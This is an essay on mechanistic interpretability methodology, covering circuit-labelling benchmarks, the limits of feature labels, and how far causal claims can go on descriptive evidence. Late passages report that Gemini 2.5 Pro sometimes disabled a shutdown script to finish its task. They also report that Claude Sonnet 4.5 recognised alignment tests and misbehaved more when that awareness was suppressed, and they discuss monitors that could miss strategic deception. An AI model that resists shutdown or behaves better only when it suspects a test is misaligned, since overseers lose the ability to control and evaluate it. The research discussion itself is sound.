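Checking a role label requires a network whose parts have known roles. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 small transformer circuits with 163 labelled parts. Each part has a short description of its job and one of five tags:

| Tag | Job | Kind of part | Number |
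|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the input at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one input and gives a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

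The correct labels come from programs. Each circuit began as a program in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. A compiler turned the program into a transformer. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, then trained a more natural-looking transformer to match it, so that particular parts correspond to particular variables in the program. Training penalised contributions from all other parts. Khan and colleagues traced each part back to its variable and wrote the label from the source code.

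One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" should give 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer is an indicator, since it marks each token as "x" or not. A head in the second layer then averages those marks over all positions up to the current one, which makes it an aggregator.

Khan and colleagues built an agent, HyVE, to recover the labels. It receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and works on one part at a time:

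1. **Observe.** It writes and runs code to record the part's activity, without intervening.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role in its own words, before seeing the five tags.
3. **Validate.** It designs and runs an intervention, then decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it proposes another, up to three in all.

After examining every part, HyVE assigns the tags, writes the descriptions and infers what the whole circuit computes. In the "x" program, the first-layer MLP's outputs for "x" were far from its outputs for other tokens, which were close to one another. From this, HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x". Swapping the MLP's outputs between "x" and non-"x" tokens then changed the circuit's output almost exactly as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

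The researchers ran HyVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower of the two grades. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human raters.

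The tag accuracies are less impressive than they look, because three of the tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. Someone who called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%, without examining any activations. Qwen's 67% is barely better, and its descriptions were mostly wrong. Even the best models were much worse at describing a part's job than at choosing a tag.

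A correct label can also come with a wrong account of how the part works. In the "x" program, HyVE correctly labeled the second-layer head as computing a running fraction, but wrongly described it as attending mainly to the "x" tokens. The head attends equally to every position. A head that attended only to "x" tokens would average only ones and output 1 every time.

### Where the agents failed

The first hypotheses were usually reasonable. On a sample of 17 parts, a human rater gave the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini an average of 1.94 out of 2 for following from the agent's observations. Qwen's hypotheses averaged 1.41, often because they included details that were not in the observations.

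More of the failures arose in validation. Human raters scored each proposed experiment from 0 to 2 on whether it would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71, though the raters agreed only modestly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, and many of its hypotheses were still unresolved after three attempts. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests were less decisive.

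One plan was to replace the output of the second-layer head in the "x" program with the average and see whether the running fraction changed. The raters gave this plan partial credit. The test would show that the head contributes to the fraction, but the result would be about the same whether the head attended equally to all positions or mainly to "x" tokens.

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the validation step. Tag accuracy fell from 79% to 73% for Claude and from 76% to 69% for Gemini, but rose by one point for Qwen. So an agent can guess many roles in these circuits from examples and recorded activity alone. Khan and colleagues rightly insist that even a correct guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as an explanation, because outside a benchmark there are no known answers to check the guesses against.

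Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often skipped that test. It matched HyVE at inferring what the whole circuit computes on 31 of the tasks, but intervened on the network in only 15 of those. In another 12 it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

### Ordinary models have no source program

InterpBench's training procedure gave each labelled part a specific variable to carry and discouraged other parts from contributing. Ordinary training does neither. A head may do different jobs on different inputs, as head 1.4 does, or several parts may share one job. The model may also not follow any short program, in which case none of the five tags would be right. High accuracy on the benchmark shows that an agent can recover roles when they exist and are cleanly separated, but not that the parts of an ordinary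 model have such roles.

Khan and colleagues therefore tried HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B involved in adding three numbers. They had to make the reference labels themselves, using ablation, patching and other tests on 99 prompts. Claude described eight of the ten parts correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong. It often treated a part's association with the answer as evidence that the part helped to produce it. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models, but Gemini's drop shows that success on the constructed circuits may not carry over to models like Llama.

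Ablating a head on its own may not reveal its role. HyVE first proposed that head 1 in layer 16 brings the third number to the end of the prompt, but rejected that when ablating the head did not reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and found that ablating it did reduce accuracy when two other heads were also missing.

For well-known circuits, researchers can compare an agent's labels with published expert labels, but expert labels can be wrong or incomplete. One published study had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, though that could still be a strong tendency. The original label concerned Mary-and-John prompts, but their agent's experiments had not consistently found the pattern on that task either.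 They also found signs that the language model behind their agent had memorised published results for at least one circuit, which means an agent can agree with an expert label without having found any evidence for it.

### Labels with stated limits

Some researchers say explicitly how little their labels establish. One automated method groups features in attribution graphs by the tokens on which they are most active across related prompts. For Gemma-2-2B and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the related prompts included "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and the method sorted 39 features into 13 groups. The largest group, "Say (Austin)", contained 11 features that were most active on words like "is" just before "Austin".

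The name "Say (Austin)" implies that these features make the model more likely to answer "Austin", but the developer had not yet tested this by removing or amplifying them. The developer calls the evidence correlational, lists ablation, steering and transfer experiments as future work, and has low confidence that the method will generalise far beyond short factual prompts. When the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, the method found a "Say (Sacramento)" group and no "Say (Austin)" group. This is useful evidence that the groups follow the expected answer, but it concerns only when the features are active. The developer also checked that the names of five groups matched their strongest activations, which is a weak test because the method had chosen the names from those activations.

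Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, similarly limit what they claim for feature labels in a monitor for AI agents. The monitor reads a model's activations before each step and predicts whether the step requires an external tool, such as a search for financial data. Linear probes on sparse-autoencoder features predicted this correctly 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. A language model labelled some of the most predictive features from their top-activating examples, using labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Tatsat and Shater call these labels "brief interpretability anchors" and warn against taking them as definitive names for circuits.

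Tatsat and Shater also limit what they claim from their ablation. Zeroing the top ten features changed the probe's decision in four of ten cases for GPT-OSS, and zeroing 200 features changed it in one of ten for Gemma. But they zeroed the features only in the probe's input and did not rerun the model, so the experiment tests what the probe depends on. They say that a claim about the model's own tool calls would require interventions while it generates text.

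Other parts of the paper are less careful. Most of the top features for GPT-OSS came from the last layer that the monitor used, and Tatsat and Shater say this suggests that the model encodes its decision late. It could equally mean that the information is easiest for a probe to read there. They prefer sparse features to raw activations because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning, even though probes on raw activations were more accurate on the same dataset (81.8% for GPT-OSS). Being able to inspect the features is an advantage if the auditor remembers that a label such as "legal and formal language" describes the text that activates a feature, and may have little to do with why the model called a tool.

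### What descriptive labels are good for

A descriptive label can be useful without establishing a role. Even a rough label for what triggers a feature helps a researcher search tens of thousands of features for the ones that respond to passwords or place names. Labels also make prompts easier to compare, as with the groups for Austin and Sacramento, and they help researchers choose experiments. If someone proposes that a head copies the third argument, the obvious next test is to add an argument at the front.

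When other people repeat a label without its conditions, a description that one group found reasonable for one set of prompts can become the standard for judging later work. Haklay and colleagues, for example, had to grade their agent against published labels. An agent that repeated "previous-token head" would have been marked correct, while one that reported the weaker pattern might have been marked wrong.

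A label can also imply too much when it is first chosen. *Case Studies*, a collection of assessments of well-known interpretability claims, calls this "interpretive inflation". One of its examples is "world model", a name for the board positions that researchers can decode from a network trained on the game Othello. *Case Studies* credits the Othello work with causal evidence as well as decoding, but "world model" still suggests a much broader understanding than keeping track of a board.

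*Case Study*, an assessment from the same collection, gives the docstring circuit a stronger label than Heimersheim and Janiak did. It says they found a circuit for "variable binding" in GPT-2 small, but they studied a different model, with four layers, and called the algorithm "docstring induction". *Case Study* also objects that positional copying would explain the results equally well, and asks for prompts on which variable binding and positional copying would give different answers. Heimersheim and Janiak had already added arguments to their prompts so that copying by line number would give the wrong answer.

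## How far a report may go on descriptive evidence

Recordings, probe scores and feature descriptions are worth publishing without any intervention, but the wording has to match what they can show. People are most likely to repeat a label without its conditions when the original report states those conditions outside the quoted sentence.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues compare the claims usually made from several interpretability methods with the claims the evidence supports. The table below makes the same comparison for six kinds of evidence, using subject-verb agreement as an example, and adds the easiest test that would support a stronger claim.

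| Evidence | Supported | Not supported | Cheapest further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds on new examples | "A linear probe can read the subject's number from layer 8." | "The model uses number in layer 8 to choose the verb." | Erase number there, retrain the probe to check, and compare with erasing random directions |
| A unit is selective | "This unit is more active on plural nouns than on singular ones." | "Agreement depends on this unit." | Silence the unit and measure agreement separately from overall accuracy |
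| A feature description scores well | "The description predicts where the feature is active in new text." | "This feature is the model's concept of plurality." | Change the feature's activity and see whether verbs change |
| An ablation does more damage than matched controls | "In these sentences, agreement suffers without this head's output." | "This head computes agreement." | Patch in the head's activity from sentences for which rival roles predict different verbs |
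| A patch changes the answer | "Activity from this head can change the verb in these prompts." | "This is the circuit for agreement." | Ablate the head, and patch from sources that share the answer but not the property |
| A transfer test succeeds against matched controls | "The head's activity carries the subject's number between these prompts." | "The head does this in all contexts, and no other part does." | Repeat the test on new wording without choosing the head again |

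If ablating a head doesn't change agreement in the tested sentences, a report can state that result, but that isn't enough to conclude that the model doesn't use the head.

Rerunning a sentence without the head can show that the head was necessary for that sentence, given a stated replacement for its output. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for ablation than the table does, because they treat necessity as a counterfactual claim. They are right, however, that neither ablation nor patching shows that a mechanism is the only one.

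### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers often support a causal claim with a good test score without stating the assumptions the claim depends on. They summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out the alternatives. Several incompatible explanations can all get excellent scores, as when two different addition algorithms both matched the same toy network perfectly.

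Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Suppose one autoencoder describes a recording by the amount of speech s and the amount of music m. A second stores u = s + m and v = s − m. Since s = (u + v)/2 and m = (u − v)/2, both allow the same reconstruction, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which description the network uses.

The preference for sparse codes distinguishes them, but which code it favours depends on the data. A clip with only speech is (1, 0) in the first code and (1, 1) in the second, so the first is sparser. If every clip contains equal amounts of speech and music, the first code gives (1, 1) and the second gives (2, 0), so training would favour the blend. Calling u "the sound feature" therefore assumes that the training data separated whatever the network separates.

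Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues that tested this kind of assumption. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder captured information missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, which might mean only that the smaller one was incomplete. But Leask and colleagues also found that features of larger autoencoders could break down into combinations of features from smaller ones, which more directly challenges the idea that each feature is a basic unit.

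### An audit of published papers

To see whether researchers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one person coded them. Two people then coded thirty papers. Lin and Liu report the agreement between these two coders as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect.

| What they coded | Ten papers | Agreement on thirty papers (κ) |
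|---|---|---|
| Whether the abstract makes a causal claim and gives a basis for it | 2 explicit claims without a basis, 8 implicit claims | 0.56 |
| Whether the main text states the assumptions | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| Whether the paper tests if the claim could be false | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 0.52 |
| Whether a validation score stands in for stated assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 0.43 |

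The two papers that clearly separated validation from identification were both critiques of existing methods. In the larger sample, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether any of the thirty papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. Lin and Liu report that none did, and consider this their most robust finding, but it rests on the ten papers, which they picked by hand and do not present as representative. They also argue that low agreement on the second item strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but it could equally show that abstracts are a poor place to look for them.

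The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
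5. The discussion explains how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

They apply this requirement to the circuit for Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 small. The paper reporting that circuit would have had to state that the circuit included all the pathways involved, that patching did not activate others, and that the difference between the two names' scores was the right measure.

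A report that calls a circuit sufficient should also state what replaced the rest of the model. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a guide to grading interpretability claims, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that one circuit's score for reproducing the behaviour on its own fell below 0.50 when they replaced the rest of the model with values from other inputs instead of averages.

### One result written three ways

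Take an invented study of head 6.3 in a 12-layer language model. Its first draft says, "Head 6.3 encodes the subject's number and computes verb agreement." If the researchers had only recorded activations, they could write:

> On 2,000 new sentences, a linear probe predicted the subject's number from the output of head 6.3 at the position just before the verb, with 96% accuracy. The best score on 100 copies of the model with random weights was 74%. The head attended mainly to the subject noun. The study includes no interventions, so it does not show whether the model uses the head's output to choose the verb.

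With a controlled ablation, they could add a causal claim about the head:

> Replacing head 6.3's output with its average lowered agreement accuracy from 94% to 71%. The same replacement in 20 other heads from nearby layers lowered it by at most 2 points, and replacing head 6.3 lowered accuracy on past-tense verbs by 1 point. The model therefore relies on this head for agreement in these sentences. The head might supply the subject's number or help another part of the model find the subject.

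The ablation removed everything the head contributes, so "the model uses this head" is a safer claim than "the model uses the subject's number here". A successful transfer test brings the claim closer to a role:

Copying head 6.3's output from sentences like "The boys near the car" into sentences like "The girl near the trees" changed the preferred verb from singular to plural in 83% of 1,000 pairs. Copying it from a sentence with a different singular subject did so in 2%. The noun nearer the verb always had the opposite number from the subject, so a head carrying that noun's number would have favoured a singular verb. In these sentences, the head's output carries the subject's number in a form that can change the preferred verb. Later layers might use this number to choose the verb, or the head might favour plural verbs directly.

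The third version omits the claim that the head "computes" number, because an earlier layer may have computed it and the head may only pass it on. To support that claim, the researchers would have to show that the head's inputs don't already contain the number in usable form, and that the head produces it from them.

### Verbs, titles, captions and names

Joshi and colleagues sorted verbs by the strength of the claim they suggest. "Predicts" and "is decodable from" suggest an association, "affects" and "mediates" suggest an intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "stores" suggest knowledge of a mechanism. By this standard, in their pilot annotation, 53.3% of claims in abstracts and 52.9% of claims elsewhere used stronger language than the method supported, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

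These figures depend heavily on how one reads ordinary words. A language model did the main annotation, with some human checking. When seven models classified the same claims using identical instructions, all seven agreed on the strength of the wording for only 34.4% of the claims. Treating conventional verbs and phrases like "the circuit" as harmless reduced the overall rate from 53.5% to 47.0%.

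"Encodes" is ambiguous even within the paper. The annotation guide groups it with the strongest claims, but the checklist for authors classes it as an association. A report that uses the word should define it, though "is decodable from" is usually simpler.

For head 6.3, the other wording should change with the evidence too:

| | Recording only | Controlled ablation | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
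| Verb | "varies with" | "contributes to" | "carries" |
| Title | "Subject number is decodable from an attention head" | "An attention head contributes to verb agreement" | "An attention head carries subject number between sentences" |
| Figure caption | "Probe accuracy for each head" | "Loss of agreement accuracy after replacing each head with its average" | "Share of verbs that changed number after copying each head's output" |
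| Label | "Subject number decodable" | "Contributes to agreement" | "Carries subject number (tested on 12 sentence types)" |

Captions need particular care because people reuse figures without the surrounding text. "Where the model stores number" would be a poor caption for a chart of probe scores.

A report can also overstate a finding by using the word "the". A linear probe finds one direction that predicts a property, but probes trained on other data may find others, so "a direction that predicts honesty" is more accurate than "the honesty direction". Whether "honesty" is the right label depends on the examples. As Joshi and colleagues point out, if the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, the data support the label "formality" equally well.

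### What a role annotation should carry

Labels circulate in databases and diagrams where nobody sees the original paper, so a role annotation should carry its own limits. If the researchers had run the ablation on head 6.3 but not the transfer test, its record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed role | Moves the subject's number to the verb's position |
| Assigned by | A language model, from attention patterns and probe scores; one researcher reviewed it |
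| Data | 2,000 English sentences of 12 types, each with a subject and a nearer noun |
| Rival labels not excluded | Helps a later head find the subject; favours plural verbs directly |
| Interventions run | Replacement with the average, with 20 other heads as controls |
| Interventions not run | Transfer between sentences; removal together with possible backup heads |
| Scope | One 12-layer model; present-tense verbs; no questions or lists |

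It matters who assigned the label because another person or model might have chosen a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that teams of neuroscientists reached different results when they used the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question. Listing the interventions that were not run is also useful, because readers can easily confuse "no effect found" with "nobody looked" after a few papers have repeated a label.

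Mechanistic Validity proposes a similar record that lists each claim's strongest and weakest evidence, main gap and scope. It also ranks each claim on five levels, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". The gap entry is useful because the next researcher can see from it what to test.

The ranking is less helpful for redundant parts, because a claim stays at the lowest level until an ablation shows that the part is necessary. In the toy network where either of two copied bits is enough, removing one doesn't change the output, but switching one on when both are off does. The record should include both results, since the label "proposed" would leave out the second.

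### When prediction is enough

Some uses of interpretability need only good predictions. A company that runs a probe to warn of deceptive behaviour wants to know how often the probe misses deception or raises false alarms. As long as the probe keeps working on new data, the company doesn't have to show that the model uses the direction the probe reads.

Interpretability researchers have moved towards this kind of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a practical goal and measure progress on a "proxy task", a smaller problem that stands in for it. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, but learned little from better reconstruction scores about what the autoencoders could do. They learned more by testing whether probes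 on sparse features generalised better to new kinds of data, and found that they mostly did not.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from fully decomposing models, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitoring what models write may therefore become less reliable, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly.

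Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it reveals something that holds outside that task. In the network with two stored bits, for example, a monitor that reads the unused bit b predicts the output with 90% accuracy. If the two bits agree only 60% of the time in new data, the monitor's accuracy falls to 60%, even though the network hasn't changed.

This is a strong argument for testing monitors on varied data, but it doesn't show that every monitor needs a causal explanation. If a monitor keeps working on many new kinds of data, it deserves some trust even if no one knows why it works. A causal explanation helps by suggesting which changes might break it. Nanda and colleagues themselves acknowledge the underlying danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would pass a test full of admissions but miss strategic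 deception.

The reply is more convincing when applied to the other work Lindsey describes. Anthropic's team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including what a model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation drove its decision. These are causal questions, which no level of predictive accuracy can answer. Researchers who seek practical rather than complete explanations have less to explain, but they still need causal evidence to say what caused an incident.

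The distinction also matters for an example Nanda and colleagues use to support their approach. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Subtracting a vector associated with this awareness raised the rate to about 8%.

The causal claim that subtracting the vector raised the rate of misbehavior is well supported. The claim that the model would misbehave this often if it did not suspect a test goes further, because it assumes that subtracting the vector removed suspicion and changed little else. One way to check this is to compare the result with the effect of subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size.

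### When identification is out of reach

Lin and Liu's rule requires researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, which they can do even if nobody ever rules out every alternative explanation of a large model. Lin and Liu took the rule from economists, who still argue about causes but expect each other to state these assumptions. Researchers who consider their work engineering can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims.

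The evidence a report needs also depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right group of directions, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from its neighbours. A report on steering can therefore leave the individual directions unnamed.

Some causal tests also take little effort. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a one-sentence instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then always complied.

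This intervention required no access to the model's activations. It shows that the behaviour depended on how the instructions ranked the two goals. It is weaker evidence that the model was "simply confused", because a model that preferred finishing its work but obeyed explicit priorities would have behaved the same way.

Researchers can run stricter tests when they can train many small networks. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud registered a prediction about a mechanism in small recurrent networks before generating 300 new networks to test it on. With the threshold fixed in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed. Nobody could train 300 frontier models for such a test, but registering a prediction before trying new prompts takes almost no effort.

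Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal directions or circuits to everyday categories such as belief and intention is too fragile, and that researchers should ground such claims in demanding tests of behaviour across many contexts. This is good advice for a label like "deception feature", which implies something about how the model will behave outside the original prompts. But behaviour alone can't show where a network uses a piece of information, because toy networks A and B behave identically but read the subject's number from different places.

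### Hedges that say nothing

If every paper had to include a section on assumptions, many authors would copy one from an earlier paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones. That could be difficult, since their own coders often disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as partial disclosure.

Vague hedges don't help readers much. Joshi and colleagues coded "may encode" as just as strong a claim as "encodes", which is harsh on careful authors but realistic about what people remember from an abstract. "More work is needed to establish causality" also doesn't help much, because it would fit any probing paper, whatever it found.

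A useful qualification gives a rival explanation specific to the experiment, with enough detail for someone to test it. For example, researchers might write, "The probe may be detecting the final 's', because the test set had no irregular plurals." If they then test "children" and "mice" and the probe still works, they can delete the sentence.
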